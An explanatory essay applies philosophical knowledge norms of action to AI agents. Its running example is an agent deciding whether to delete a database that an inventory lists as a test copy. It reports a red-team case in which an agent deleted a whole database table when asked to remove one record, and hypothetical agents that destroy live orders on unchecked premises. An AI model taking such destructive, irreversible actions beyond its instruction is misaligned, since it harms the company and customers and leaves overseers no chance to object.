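# Knowledge norms of practical reasoning applied to AI agents

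## Knowledge, confidence and reasons for acting

Knowledge norms of practical reasoning are principles about what someone may rely on when deciding what to do. According to the best-known norm, a person may act on a proposition only if they know it. Philosophers developed these principles with humans in mind. AI agents now take consequential actions on uncertain information too, but few published works examine how the principles would apply to them.

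Suppose a company tells an AI agent to clear unused data off its servers. The agent finds a database that an inventory file lists as a test copy, and must decide whether to delete it. Let p be the proposition "this database is a test copy". If p is true, deletion frees some storage and harms nobody, but if p is false, the database holds the company's live customer orders and deletion destroys them.

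An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions. In most current agents, a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, chooses the actions. The agent reads the instruction and any relevant files, infers what to do next, and calls a tool, for example to run a command or send a message. It then reads the result and repeats the cycle. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that mistakes have different consequences when a system can act. A user can notice and ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that makes the same mistake may already have deleted a record or submitted a form, and no later message will restore the record. An unchecked assumption at an early step also carries over into later steps, and agents usually proceed without recording their assumptions, so nobody gets a chance to object. One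 failure they cite, from a catalogue by Microsoft's AI Red Team, is an agent deleting a whole database table when a user asked it to "get rid of" a single record.

### Belief, credence and knowledge

The agent might believe p, be 98% confident of p, have a justified but false belief in p, or know p, and it could issue the same delete command in each case. We can apply these terms as we would to a human administrator doing the same job, and set aside for now whether they are literally true of an AI system.

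To believe p, in the sense that matters for knowledge, is to have settled the question of whether p, which philosophers call outright belief. According to Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, someone who believes p outright is disposed to use p as a premise in reasoning about what to do. An agent in this state reasons "this is a test copy, nobody needs the test copies, so I can delete it", without considering the chance that the copy contains live orders.

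Confidence, by contrast, comes in fine degrees. A credence is an agent's degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (maximal confidence that it is false) to 1 (maximal confidence that it is true). Jackson's *The relationship between belief and credence* gives the examples of a credence of about 0.9999 that 1 + 1 = 2 and one of about 0.9 that tomorrow will be sunny. An agent that is 98% confident of p has a credence of 0.98 in p.

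Williamson's example of a lottery player called Lottie is meant to show that a high credence, such as 0.98, is not itself a belief. Lottie holds one ticket in a fair lottery of 10,000. Her credence that it will lose is 0.9999 and she bets accordingly, but she forms no belief about whether it will lose. Then the ticket wins. Lottie was not mistaken, since the chance of losing really was 0.9999, but she would have been if she had believed outright that the ticket would lose. Similarly, if the agent puts p at 0.98 on good statistics and the database turns out to be live, its estimate may still have been sound, whereas an agent that believed p would have been wrong. The two states also supply different premises. "This is a test copy" entails that deletion will destroy no live orders, but "this is 98% likely to be a test copy" does not.

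Not everyone accepts that belief and credence are separate states. Jackson surveys views on which belief is a credence of 1 or a credence above some threshold, views on which a credence is a belief about a probability, and views on which neither state reduces to the other. A related proposal, that one ought to believe whatever one rationally holds with high enough credence, faces the lottery paradox. Suppose an agent knows that exactly two of 100 identical-looking databases are live and the rest are test copies, but cannot tell which are which. Its credence that any given one is a test copy should be 0.98. If that is enough for belief, the agent should believe of each database that it is a test copy and, combining these beliefs, that all 100 are. But it knows that two are live. Some philosophers conclude that high credence is not enough for rational belief, and others that it can be rational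 to believe each of several claims without being rational to believe their conjunction.

A belief is justified when it has adequate support and is based on that support. Some philosophers think support is a matter of fit with the believer's evidence, and others think it is the reliability of the process that produced the belief. An agent that had the inventory open but concluded p from the length of the database's name would have good evidence for p, but its belief would be unjustified because it was not based on that evidence.

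Gettier (1963) noted at the start of *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that a justified belief can be false. Suppose the inventory has been right about every other database so far, and the tables in this one have names beginning with "test". The agent believes p on that basis. But this morning an engineer connected the live shop to the database and told nobody, so p is false even though the agent's belief is justified.

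That agent does not know p, because knowledge requires truth. Most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) agree that nobody can know a falsehood, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001). When spectators say they "knew" the home team would lose and it then wins, most epistemologists take them to be exaggerating. On the usual view, knowledge also requires outright belief, so an agent with a credence of 0.98 in p but no outright belief does not know p either. A true belief that is only a guess is not knowledge. Someone who becomes convinced, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does.

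Gettier described two cases in which a justified true belief is not knowledge, and such cases now carry his name. Turri passes on a recipe for making them: start with a justified belief, add bad luck that would normally make it false, then add good luck that cancels the bad. Suppose the inventory lists the database as a test copy, which was correct when someone wrote it. Last week an engineer moved the live orders into the database and forgot to update the inventory. An hour ago a second engineer moved the orders out and refilled the database with test data. Now the agent reads the inventory and concludes p. The belief is true, and the agent has good evidence for it, but the inventory had the same entry two hours ago, when p was false. Because the agent is right by luck, most epistemologists would deny that it knows p, even though deleting the database would do no harm.

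No analysis of what knowledge requires beyond justified true belief has won wide acceptance. One popular candidate is safety, which requires that p be true in all nearby possible situations in which one believes it. The agent's belief seems to fail this test, since p would still have been false if the second engineer had taken a longer lunch. Philosophers disagree about how close a situation must be to count as nearby.

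### Expected value

Expected value is a way of scoring an option whose outcome is uncertain. One lists the possible outcomes, gives each a number for how good it would be, multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results. Decision theorists usually speak of utility, meaning how desirable an outcome is by the lights of whoever is choosing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. For an agent working on a company's behalf, the numbers would presumably be the company's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the general formula. With c for the credence in each possible state of the world and u for the utility of the outcome in that state, it is:

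EU(act) = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

Suppose leaving the database alone is worth 0, deleting a test copy is worth 1, and deleting the live orders is worth −30. If the agent has a credence of 0.98 in p, that the database is a test copy, deletion has an expected utility of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−30) = 0.38, which is better than leaving it alone. If deleting the live orders is instead worth −100, the expected utility is 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, and the agent should leave the database alone. The agent's confidence is the same in both cases, but the greater potential loss raises the action threshold, which is the confidence required for deletion.

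In *Knowledge and Action*, the philosophers Hawthorne and Stanley describe and argue against the standard decision-theoretic picture, on which the rational option is the one with the highest expected utility, given the agent's credences and utilities. Knowledge has no role in this picture. On this picture, someone can know p but lack the confidence to act on it, and high confidence can make an action rational without knowledge.

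The knowledge norm of action challenges this picture. Under this norm, one should treat a proposition as a reason for acting only if one knows it. To treat p as a reason is to use p as a premise in deciding what to do. The calculation above gives the same result whether p is false, true, or true only by luck, so long as the credence stays at 0.98. Under the norm, the agent may not reason from p if p is false or true only by luck.

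### Reasons

A reason for acting, in the sense that bears on what one should do, is a fact that counts in favour of an action. Suppose customer orders are reaching the database every minute and are recorded in its access log. That is a reason for the agent to leave the database alone, even if it hasn't opened the log. Similarly, Hawthorne and Stanley say that a person's unkindness is a reason not to go out with them, even for someone who doesn't know about it.

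Before the agent reads the log, this reason exists but the agent does not have it. Reading the log gives the agent the reason. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a reason. Some say that one must know the fact, and others that one must be in a position to know it, or must reasonably believe it. What someone ought to do can also depend on whether we consider all the reasons there are or only those the person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) recounts a case of Judith Thomson's in which, by a freak coincidence, flipping the light switch at home will badly burn a neighbour. One ought not to flip the switch relative to all the facts, but one may do so relative to the facts one knows. An agent is in much the same position when it faces a live database that every available record lists as a test copy.

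An agent can have a reason to do something and still do it for a different reason. Suppose the agent has read in the log that orders are coming in, which gives it a reason to leave the database alone. If it leaves the database alone only because it lacks permission to delete anything, it is acting on the missing permission and not on the orders.

People also act on things that are false. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes, falsely, that she has been unfaithful. His belief helps explain the killing, but he deliberated about Desdemona's conduct, not his own state of mind. Similarly, an AI agent that has just destroyed live orders might record that it deleted the database "because it was a test copy", and an engineer would have to correct this to "because the agent believed it was". Philosophers disagree about whether to call the false proposition the agent's reason or only an apparent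 reason. Either way, the agent treated it as a reason, since one can reason from a false premise as easily as from a true one.

### Norms and excuses

Philosophers in this debate usually use "norm" to mean a condition on doing something permissibly. In the general form given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, one must do a certain thing only if one knows a certain proposition. Someone can break a norm without deserving blame. A driver whose speedometer reads low, for example, can break the speed limit through no fault of their own. An excuse, such as the faulty speedometer, removes blame for breaking a norm without showing that the person kept it.

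Hawthorne and Stanley apply the distinction to a doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe. The doctor is negligent on the face of it, and cannot defend the act by pointing out that the needle turned out to be safe. In their view, a doctor who was aware of not knowing that the needle was safe has no excuse, but we are more open to excusing one who was unaware of this.

Two agents each delete live orders. One relied on an inventory that had been right about everything else. The other noticed that the inventory was two years old and went ahead anyway. Under a knowledge norm, neither should have deleted the orders, because neither knew p, but only the first has much of an excuse. The agent in the Gettier case also broke the norm, although it caused no damage that would need excusing.

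Defenders of knowledge norms use this distinction to answer the objection that a careful agent with bad luck did nothing wrong. They reply that the agent has an excuse because it acted reasonably, but that it would need an excuse only if it had violated the norm. Critics, writing mostly about the parallel norm for assertion, object that this reply is too general or that it multiplies the senses in which conduct can be proper.

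## The principle that one should act only on what one knows

Hawthorne and Stanley give the knowledge norm of action in two forms. The Action-Knowledge Principle sets a single condition: one should "treat the proposition that p as a reason for acting only if" one knows that p. The Reason-Knowledge Principle runs in both directions:

*When a choice is p-dependent, it is appropriate to treat p as a reason for acting if and only if one knows that p.*

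A choice is p-dependent if the best option on the assumption that p is true differs from the best option on the assumption that p is false. The agent deciding whether to delete a database faces such a choice when p is "this database is a test copy", because deletion is best if p is true and leaving the database alone is best if p is false. The choice does not depend on whether the database was created on a Tuesday, and it would be odd to call the day of the week an appropriate reason for deleting it, even if the agent knew it. Hawthorne and Stanley do not claim that only propositions on which a choice depends can be reasons. The storage that deletion would free is a reason to delete even a live database, but other reasons outweigh it so heavily that the best option is the same with or without it.

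"Appropriate" here means permissible, since requiring people to use everything relevant they know in every decision would be too demanding. Hawthorne and Stanley also suggest a matching norm for belief, under which one should treat p as a reason for believing something else only if one knows p. An agent that infers "nobody will miss this data" from p would then need to know p when it makes that inference, before it decides whether to delete anything.

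In *Must We Act Only on What We Know?*, Littlejohn suspects that the two-way principle is controversial mainly because it makes knowledge necessary. The claim that knowledge is also sufficient seems harmless to some people, although it is used in arguments that higher stakes make knowledge harder to have.

### Premises and actions

The norm governs which premises someone may use, and leaves open which action is best. Hawthorne and Stanley illustrate this with a doctor considering an operation that might well kill the patient but is worth the risk. The doctor operates on the premise that the patient will not die. Operating is the right choice, but the doctor does not know that the patient will survive, and so should not have used that as a reason. Relying on such a premise can cause harm even when it leads to the right choice, because a doctor who takes it as settled that the patient will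 live sees no need to keep a resuscitation team nearby.

Hawthorne and Stanley accept that expected utility determines which action is rational. In the earlier calculation, for an agent that was 98% confident of p, deleting the database was the better option when the possible loss was smaller, and leaving it alone was better when the loss was larger. An agent that reasons from p itself ("this is a test copy") deletes the database in both cases, because that premise rules out the loss. If it does not know p, its reasoning violates the norm in both cases, even though deletion was the better option in the first. In that case, it could have reached the same decision from the premise that p is very likely, provided it knew that.

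An earlier principle from the philosophers Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath does not rule out this kind of mistake. They proposed, roughly, that it is rational for someone who knows p to act as if p. As Hawthorne and Stanley point out, this permits people to rely on what they know but does not restrict them from relying on what they do not know. The doctor's reasoning satisfies the principle because operating is better than not operating, both overall and on the assumption that the patient survives.

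### Evidence from everyday criticism

Hawthorne and Stanley argue for the norm from the way people criticise one another. They claim that the Action-Knowledge Principle is the most direct explanation of our reactions to a range of cases. In one, Hannah and Sarah are looking for a restaurant that will hold their table only for a limited time. Hannah follows a hunch down the wrong street, and Sarah can naturally complain that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way because she didn't know the restaurant was there. In another, John drops his health insurance because he feels healthy, and his mother can point out that he doesn't know he won't fall ill.

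The best-known case involves a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a first prize of $5,000. Someone offers the holder of a one-dollar ticket a cent for it. The holder reasons that the ticket will lose, so keeping it will bring nothing and selling it will bring a cent, and concludes that they ought to sell. Hawthorne and Stanley call this reasoning absurd. The steps after the first are fine, since a holder who knew from the draw that the ticket had lost could reason the same way. The natural explanation for the absurdity is that before the draw the holder doesn't know that the ticket will lose.

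Selling is a bad deal, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of $5,000 is worth 50 cents on average, but that does not seem to be the only thing wrong with the reasoning. Hawthorne and Stanley also consider someone who accepts five dollars for a ticket with an expected return of two dollars. Selling is the right choice in that case, yet "this ticket will lose" still seems an unacceptable reason for it, even if the ticket does lose.

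Conditional orders seem to follow the same rule. Suppose a guard has orders to shoot a prisoner if and only if the prisoner is trying to escape. We would fault a guard who knew of an escape attempt and didn't shoot, and also one who shot on a baseless hunch, even if the hunch was correct. Similarly, suppose a head chef tells a sous-chef to take a cake out of the oven if it is done. A sous-chef who takes it out without knowing whether it is done looks incompetent, even if the cake is perfect.

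Judgments of negligence also fit the principle. A parent who lets a child play near a dog without knowing whether it bites seems negligent, like the doctor with the untested needle. The charge still applies even if the dog does not bite or the parent was very confident that it wouldn't.

Hawthorne and Stanley use a case of remarriage to argue that justified belief is not enough. Hannah's husband Mordechai goes missing in a war. After five years she reasonably assumes he is dead and remarries, but he then returns from captivity. In their view, he can fairly complain that she should not have remarried without knowing he had died, and he need not accept her justified belief even as an excuse. They add that English speakers use "know" far more readily than "justified belief" when criticising actions, which would be surprising if justification were the basic standard.

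Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, doubts that the practice of citing knowledge to defend or criticise actions reveals a norm. Suppose someone defends giving Alison the biggest helping of stew by saying that she is training for a marathon. The defence may be good, but marathon training is not necessary for deserving the biggest helping, since Sarah might deserve it for being pregnant. Nor is it sufficient, since Sarah might be starving. Similarly, people can cite knowledge in defence of an action without knowledge being either necessary or sufficient for acting well. They also cite things other than knowledge. A mother may tell her daughter that she shouldn't have left a party so late when she wasn't certain there would be a bus, and someone still at the office may defend this by saying what the train timetable lists. Brown concludes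 that the standard for relying on a premise varies with context, and is sometimes knowledge, sometimes less and sometimes more.

Another weakness is that many of the cases compare knowledge only with a hunch and skip everything in between. Littlejohn varies the restaurant case to fill the gap. Suppose Hannah has eaten there for years and relies on her excellent memory, but the restaurant moved three days ago after a fire. Sarah can still complain that Hannah didn't know where it was. She can also complain if Hannah guesses and happens to be right. But suppose Hannah's memory is correct, and a rival restaurant has tricked all the local papers into reporting a fire and a move that never happened. Littlejohn thinks Hannah still doesn't know where the restaurant is, because the hoax could easily have misled her, yet here the complaint sounds wrong. This suggests that Sarah is asking for a true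 belief with decent grounds, which people often loosely call knowledge.

The remarriage case has the same limitation. It may count against a norm of justified belief, but Hannah's belief was also false, so a norm of justified true belief would explain Mordechai's complaint just as well. Of Hawthorne and Stanley's main cases, only the lottery seems to require a stronger norm, since the ticket holder's belief can be true and has overwhelming statistical support.

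Littlejohn also replies to the lottery case. The ticket holder is usually said not to know that the ticket will lose because that belief could easily have been false. Suppose you are on your way to meet Hannah at her usual restaurant, unaware that she has bought a lottery ticket and would celebrate somewhere grander if it won. Whether you are right about where she will be also depends on the draw, yet it seems fine to act on your belief. Littlejohn infers that the fault in the ticket holder's reasoning cannot just be a lack of knowledge. A defender of the norm could answer that you do know where Hannah will be, and that the usual explanation of why the ticket holder lacks knowledge is mistaken.

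### Beliefs that are false or true by luck

The more direct objection is that people often seem to reason well from things they do not know. Mueller (2021), in *The knowledge norm of apt practical reasoning*, gives the example of Jason, who remembers putting milk in the fridge last night and goes to get a glass, but a burglar has stolen the milk. He doesn't know that there is milk in the fridge, because there isn't any, yet it seems rational for him to treat "there is milk in the fridge" as a reason to go there. This seems just as rational if his roommate, who normally buys only soy milk, has since put a fresh carton of ordinary milk in the fridge. Jason's belief is then true, but only by luck, so he still doesn't know that there is milk in the fridge.

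In Brown's version, a woman leaves her office at noon to meet her partner for lunch at one. She has just checked the railway's website, which lists an express at 12:20. A hacker has replaced all the current timetables with last season's, but the express happens to run at 12:20 in both. She has a justified true belief that the train will run, but she doesn't know that it will. If her partner later heard about the hacking, he would not tell her that she should have left earlier. One could suggest that we approve of her action, which gets her to lunch on time, and mistake this for approval of her reasoning. Brown replies that even when we consider the reasoning alone, it seems wrong to say that she shouldn't have used the premise that there was a train at 12:20.

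Brown also reverses the case, so that someone seems to be at fault for not acting on something he doesn't know. A couple leave each other shopping lists on the kitchen table, and one day their children put a made-up list there for fun. The man reads "potatoes" on it and concludes that the house has run out. He happens to be right, but he comes home with only beer. It would be ridiculous for him to defend himself by saying that he hadn't known they were out of potatoes. Yet if the knowledge norm is right, it was not appropriate for him to treat "we are out of potatoes" as a reason, so it is hard to see how he could be at fault for ignoring it. Hawthorne and Stanley could reply that he did know that a list on the table had potatoes on it, and that this was reason enough to buy some.

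Littlejohn accepts that acting on a false belief is wrong in some way, and objects only to the further demand that a true belief must not be true by luck. In one example, Audrey owes Coop ten dollars, and they have unknowingly stopped in a place full of counterfeit notes. The notes in her pocket happen to be real. She hands over ten dollars, believing that this pays off her debt, and it does. On the usual view of such cases, she doesn't know that she has repaid Coop. Littlejohn sees nothing wrong with her relying on that belief, because Coop has his money and an onlooker who knew all about the counterfeits would have no reason to advise her against paying.

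Littlejohn also argues that the norm can conflict with a duty. Suppose that a prison guard has orders to shoot George, a prisoner who is trying to escape. The guard correctly believes, on good evidence, that George is an escaping prisoner. But he does not know it, because there are actors in the prison dressed as inmates, and he could easily have been looking at one of them without realizing it. Under the norm, the guard may not use the one premise that would justify shooting George, so Littlejohn argues that he both ought and ought not to shoot. This argument assumes that if the guard may not use the premise, he ought not to shoot. Hawthorne and Stanley could reject that assumption, since they separate the choice of premises from the choice of actions. They would still have to accept that the guard has an order to carry out and may not reason from the fact that makes it apply.

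### Norms weaker than knowledge

Littlejohn proposes instead that, when a choice is p-dependent, one may treat p as a reason if and only if one justifiably believes p and p is true. He connects this with an old idea that there are two ways to go wrong: bringing about something bad and not caring enough whether one does. Relying on a false premise is the first kind of failure, and relying on a carelessly adopted one is the second. Someone whose belief is true and well supported avoids both, and Littlejohn finds it hard to see why it should also matter whether the belief is true by luck.

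Other philosophers drop the requirement of truth. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Knowledge in an Uncertain World*, Fantl and McGrath argue that justification good enough for knowledge warrants relying on a proposition even when it is false or true only by luck. Ram Neta likewise holds that knowing a proposition is sufficient but not necessary for treating it as a reason. Neta holds that asserting something requires a justified belief that one knows it, and a similar rule for action would allow both Jason and the train passenger to reason as they do.

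Mikkel Gerken proposes that how much warrant, or rational support, someone needs for believing p before acting on it depends on the practical context. An inventory entry might be enough warrant for deleting a database that has a full backup, but not for deleting one whose data could never be restored. The requirement does not include truth, so a false belief can meet it.

Gerken begins his case for warranted false belief, in *The New Evil Demon and the Devil in the Details*, with a bet. A stranger bets you $100 that a particular ticket will win a lottery with a billion tickets. You take the bet, the ticket wins, and he tells you that you shouldn't have bet against it. He is right if "should" concerns how things turned out, but wrong if it concerns what was rational. Gerken draws the same distinction for perception. A boy called Silas sees a perfect hologram of a gold coin in a display case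 and believes the case contains a coin. His belief is false, but Gerken regards it as warranted because it comes from good eyesight in a world where things that look like coins usually are coins.

Gerken also warns that people tend to judge decisions by their results, which psychologists call outcome bias. This could explain some of our sympathy for Mordechai, since few people would criticise Hannah for remarrying if he had died in the war. Outcome bias does not explain the case of the parent and the dog, where we see negligence even though nothing bad happened.

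The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Littlejohn against the mixed view that justified belief is enough for drawing conclusions but only knowledge is enough for acting on them. Suppose a host justifiably believes that a bottle contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. On the mixed view, the host may conclude "I can make my guests another round of drinks" but may not act on that conclusion. The host would be required to believe one thing and act as if it were in doubt, which seems absurd. If this is right, the same standard applies to premises in reasoning about what to believe and about what to do, whichever standard that is.

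### The reply that such agents have an excuse

Hawthorne and Stanley say that people like Jason and the train passenger, who have every reason to think they know, break the norm but have an excuse. They treat hurried decisions the same way. Someone fighting off an axe murderer has no time to sort out inconsistent beliefs, and nobody would blame them for the inconsistency, but it is still a failure of rationality.

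Brown finds this unconvincing because it seems positively appropriate, not merely blameless, for the train passenger to rely on the timetable.

Critics also object to the reply in general. One objection is that it multiplies senses of "proper". *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction* (Boult 2017) traces the distinction at issue to Keith DeRose. Conduct has primary propriety if it complies with the norm, and secondary propriety if the person reasonably believes that it complies. The passenger's reasoning therefore has secondary but not primary propriety. A critic can ask why primary propriety should be the one that matters, when our ordinary judgment seems to follow secondary propriety. Another objection is that the reply is too general, since one could defend a norm requiring absolute certainty in the same way, by saying that everyone who reasonably acts on less has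 an excuse.

Gerken's objection, as Boult presents it, concerns people who cannot think about their own knowledge. Suppose a small child mistakes a realistic fake apple for a real one and acts on the belief that there is an apple on the table. The child does not deserve criticism. But a young enough child cannot think "I know that there is an apple on the table", and so cannot reasonably believe that it is complying with a knowledge norm. If having an excuse is a matter of reasonably believing that one is complying, the child has no excuse. Saying that it has one anyway looks like an ad hoc way to save the norm.

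Boult finds a better account of excuses in Williamson's work. Williamson thinks a norm usually brings weaker norms with it. If it is bad to break a promise, there is also something bad about lacking the disposition to keep promises, and about not doing what a person with that disposition would do. Someone can have an excuse for breaking a norm if they did what a person disposed to follow it would have done in the same situation. A child can meet this condition without having any thoughts about knowledge.

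Littlejohn, in *A justification for excuses*, also defends the reply, having come to accept that a belief is justified only if it is knowledge. The defence draws on criminal law. Agnes uses force against an attacker. Bertrand, with similar evidence and abilities, uses force against an innocent person who only looks like an attacker. Both act reasonably. But a bystander who knew the facts should help Agnes and stop Bertrand, because the innocent person still has a right not to be attacked. Bertrand has therefore done something wrong and has at most an excuse.

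Littlejohn thinks this does not insult Bertrand, because even a perfectly virtuous person can need an excuse. Young children and people who are insane have exemptions instead, because they cannot answer for what they do, whereas Bertrand can answer for what he did and has lived up to our expectations. If we accept this distinction, Gerken's child may have an exemption rather than an excuse, and the knowledge norm would need no special account of the case.

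The comparison with self-defence is a good argument that reasonable people can go wrong by acting on false beliefs, but it gives less support to the idea that they also go wrong by acting on beliefs that are true by luck. A bystander who knew all the facts would stop Bertrand but would let Audrey pay her debt. Littlejohn uses the comparison to support only part of the knowledge view, and supports the rest with other considerations, including our judgments about lotteries.

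### What kind of norm it could be

In *No Epistemic Norm for Action*, Simion (2018) argues that both sides have misdescribed their subject. They usually assume that a rule about how much support one needs before acting on p is an epistemic norm, of the same kind as norms for belief and evidence. Simion compares this with driving. Traffic law may allow 50 km/h in town, but if your sister gets carsick at that speed, you should drive below 30. That requirement concerns speed, but it is a moral requirement and not a traffic rule, because its purpose is to keep your sister from getting sick. Similarly, "do not jump in the lake unless you know how to swim" mentions knowledge, but its purpose is to keep you alive.

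Simion proposes that the type of a norm depends on the goal it serves, and that an activity has norms of a given type only if it characteristically aims at goals of that type. Assertion has epistemic norms because people use it to share knowledge, which is not the aim of eating breakfast or buying chocolate. So there is no epistemic norm for action in general, although moral and prudential norms may still require people to know certain things before they act. "Do not delete a database unless you know that it is a test copy" would then be a moral or prudential rule, because its purpose is to protect customers' orders.

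Simion allows that practical reasoning may have its own epistemic norm, since one of its functions is arguably to produce knowledge of what one ought to do. Hawthorne and Stanley's principles are about premises, so they could accept this and limit their claim to reasoning. But they would then lose some of their evidence. The judgments about the guard, the dog and the needle are mostly about what someone did, and an action can be morally or prudentially wrong without any epistemic fault in the reasoning behind it. The cases of the doctor who rightly operates and the ticket holder who rightly sells for five dollars would still be relevant, because there we approve of the action but object to the premise.

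Mueller revises the knowledge norm for reasoning so that reasoning which treats p as a reason can be apt only if one knows p. He treats practical reasoning as a performance, like an archer's shot, and assesses it using three terms from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. Reasoning is accurate if it leads to an intention that could achieve the person's goal in the actual circumstances, adroit if it shows intellectual skill, and apt if it is accurate because of that skill. If one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Jason's reasoning is also accurate and adroit but not apt when a burglar takes his milk and a roommate happens to replace it.

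The argument for this norm is that the kinds of luck that prevent knowledge also seem to prevent aptness. Mueller tests this claim on beliefs like Jason's, on lottery tickets, and on a traveller who plans to shelter in the one real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. A possible counterexample is someone who wants to paint a wall any colour and succeeds by reasoning from the false belief that a bucket of red paint contains blue paint. Mueller replies that the success was lucky, because the belief could equally have been false because the bucket contained blueberry jelly.

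Unlike the Action-Knowledge Principle, Mueller's norm is evaluative. It sets a standard for the best reasoning, as sharpness is a standard for knives, but does not forbid reasoning that falls short. Mueller can therefore agree with the critics that Jason's reasoning is rational and deserves no criticism. "You didn't know" is a fair complaint against someone who could have found out and needlessly settled for less, but not against someone who had to decide at once. But the norm leaves open the original question of whether someone may use a premise they do not know.

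### The database under the rival norms

Two versions of the earlier database example show how these norms differ. In both, the agent relies on a generally accurate inventory. In the first, p is false because the database went live this morning. In the second, p is true only by luck, because the database held live orders until an hour ago. None of the authors discusses this example, but their norms apply to it as follows.

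| Norm | p false but well supported | p true by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Agent breaks the norm, with an excuse | Agent breaks the norm, with an excuse |
| Justified true belief | Agent breaks the norm, with an excuse | Agent keeps the norm |
| Justified belief | Agent keeps the norm | Agent keeps the norm |
| Warrant adequate to the context | Depends on whether the inventory is good enough evidence for so risky a deletion | Same as when p is false |
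| Apt reasoning | Skilful but inaccurate, so not apt | Skilful and accurate, but not apt |

The justified-belief row assumes that the inventory would normally be good enough evidence for knowledge. The warrant norm can require stronger evidence. If nobody could restore the live orders, an inventory entry might not be enough evidence to act on, and the agent would then have reasoned badly in both versions, including the one in which deletion did no harm.

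When p is false, an engineer who knows that the database is live should stop the deletion. Defenders of the knowledge norm and the justified-true-belief norm can say this is because the agent is about to act on a premise it should not use. Defenders of the weaker norms can say that the engineer has information the agent lacks, and that saving the orders is reason enough to step in. These explanations differ over whether the agent's reasoning was at fault.

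When p is true by luck, an engineer who knows that the database now holds only test data has no reason to stop the deletion. Something still needs fixing, because two hours earlier the same inventory entry would have led the agent to destroy live orders. Under the knowledge norm, and by Mueller's standard of aptness, the agent's reasoning was defective because it depended on that entry. Under the justified-true-belief and justified-belief norms, the only defect is in the inventory.

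## Acting on probabilities

The most serious objection to the knowledge norm of action is that people often have to act without knowing which option will turn out best, and can do so rationally. Hawthorne and Stanley discuss a driver who reaches a fork in the road on the way to a restaurant. The driver has no map, cannot phone anyone, and thinks the restaurant is somewhat more likely to be on the left. Turning left is clearly the rational choice, even though the driver does not know that the restaurant is on the left.

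The objection is credited to the philosopher Stephen Schiffer. In his example, Jane is 40% confident that it will rain, so she takes an umbrella. She doesn't know that it will rain, and even thinks it probably won't, but her decision seems fully justified. Schiffer adds that decision theory already explains why without using the concept of knowledge, because taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility.

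In *Should one act only upon what one knows?*, Schwarz gives two more cases. Mary is looking for Fred in a park, sees his friend Ted on the left, and turns that way because the two are often there together. Alexandre has been waiting in a cafe for hours and doubts that Veronique will ever come, but he wants to see her so badly that he stays. Schwarz wouldn't blame either of them, even if Fred and Veronique were somewhere else. Alexandre's case is particularly awkward for the norm, because he doesn't even believe Veronique will come.

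### Known probabilities as premises

Hawthorne and Stanley reply with their distinction between choosing actions and choosing premises. If the probability that the restaurant is on the left is 0.7, the driver should probably turn left. But the driver must not use "the restaurant is on the left" as a premise. They may instead reason from "the restaurant is probably on the left", which is a different proposition, if they know it.

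The probability here is epistemic, meaning how probable a proposition is given everything the agent knows. It can differ from the agent's credence, since a driver might feel sure of the way for no good reason. Suppose the driver has asked five people for directions and three pointed left, so the epistemic probability that the restaurant is to the left is 0.6. The driver can turn left because the restaurant is more likely to be there, or because three out of five people said so. The second reason isn't about probability. Hawthorne and Stanley claim that whenever someone properly acts on a known probability, they could instead have acted on the known facts that make the proposition that probable.

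Reasoning from "it is likely to rain" differs from reasoning from "it will rain". Someone who thinks rain is likely might take an umbrella on a walk, whereas someone who believes it will rain might cancel the walk. The degree of likelihood also matters, because there is nearly always some chance of rain. The walker's reason for taking an umbrella is that rain is likely enough to make carrying it worthwhile.

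An agent that knows that 98 of 100 identical-looking databases are test copies may reason from that figure and weigh the possible loss, but it must not reason from the premise "this is a test copy" about any one of them.

This reply might seem to undermine some of the original evidence for the norm. When Sarah complains that Hannah didn't know where the restaurant was, it seems Hannah could answer that it was probably down that street. Hawthorne and Stanley say that a fairly good chance is often not enough to justify walking on when one could stop and ask. They add that people who don't know where a restaurant is rarely have evidence that makes its location almost certain, so when they lack knowledge, the probability is usually too low as well. This is plausible for restaurants, but less so for an agent working from statistics, which can easily assign a claim a probability of 0.98 without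 knowing that it is true. Schiffer could also reply that if a lack of knowledge usually goes with a low probability, "you didn't know" may just be a convenient way of saying "it wasn't probable enough".

### Agents who do not know the probability

The reply requires people to know something about probabilities, or at least the facts behind them. To treat "p has probability r" as a reason, one must know that p has probability r given everything one knows, a requirement that Cresto (2010) calls "a problematic demand" in *On Reasons and Epistemic Rationality*.

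Hawthorne and Stanley accept that people sometimes cannot meet the demand to know the probabilities they act on. Suppose someone's evidence makes p 50% likely, which makes one contract a better choice than another, but the person doesn't know that p is 50% likely. The probability is then a reason to choose the first contract, but the person cannot choose it for that reason. The demand is easier to meet when a rough estimate will do. A driver deciding which way to turn only has to know that left is more likely than right to be the correct way, not exactly how likely it is.

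Agents sometimes lack the time to make even a rough estimate. In *Do We Really Need a Knowledge-Based Decision Theory?*, Fassio and Gao adapt a well-known case about ten miners who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B as flood water approaches. Rescuers can block one shaft or neither. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, blocking the other saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. If each shaft is equally likely, blocking one saves five miners on average, so the rescuers should block neither. In the new version, the rescuers know facts that make it 99% probable that the miners are in shaft A, but they have no time to work this out. Given everything they know, blocking A saves 9.9 miners on average, but blocking neither still seems to be the responsible choice.

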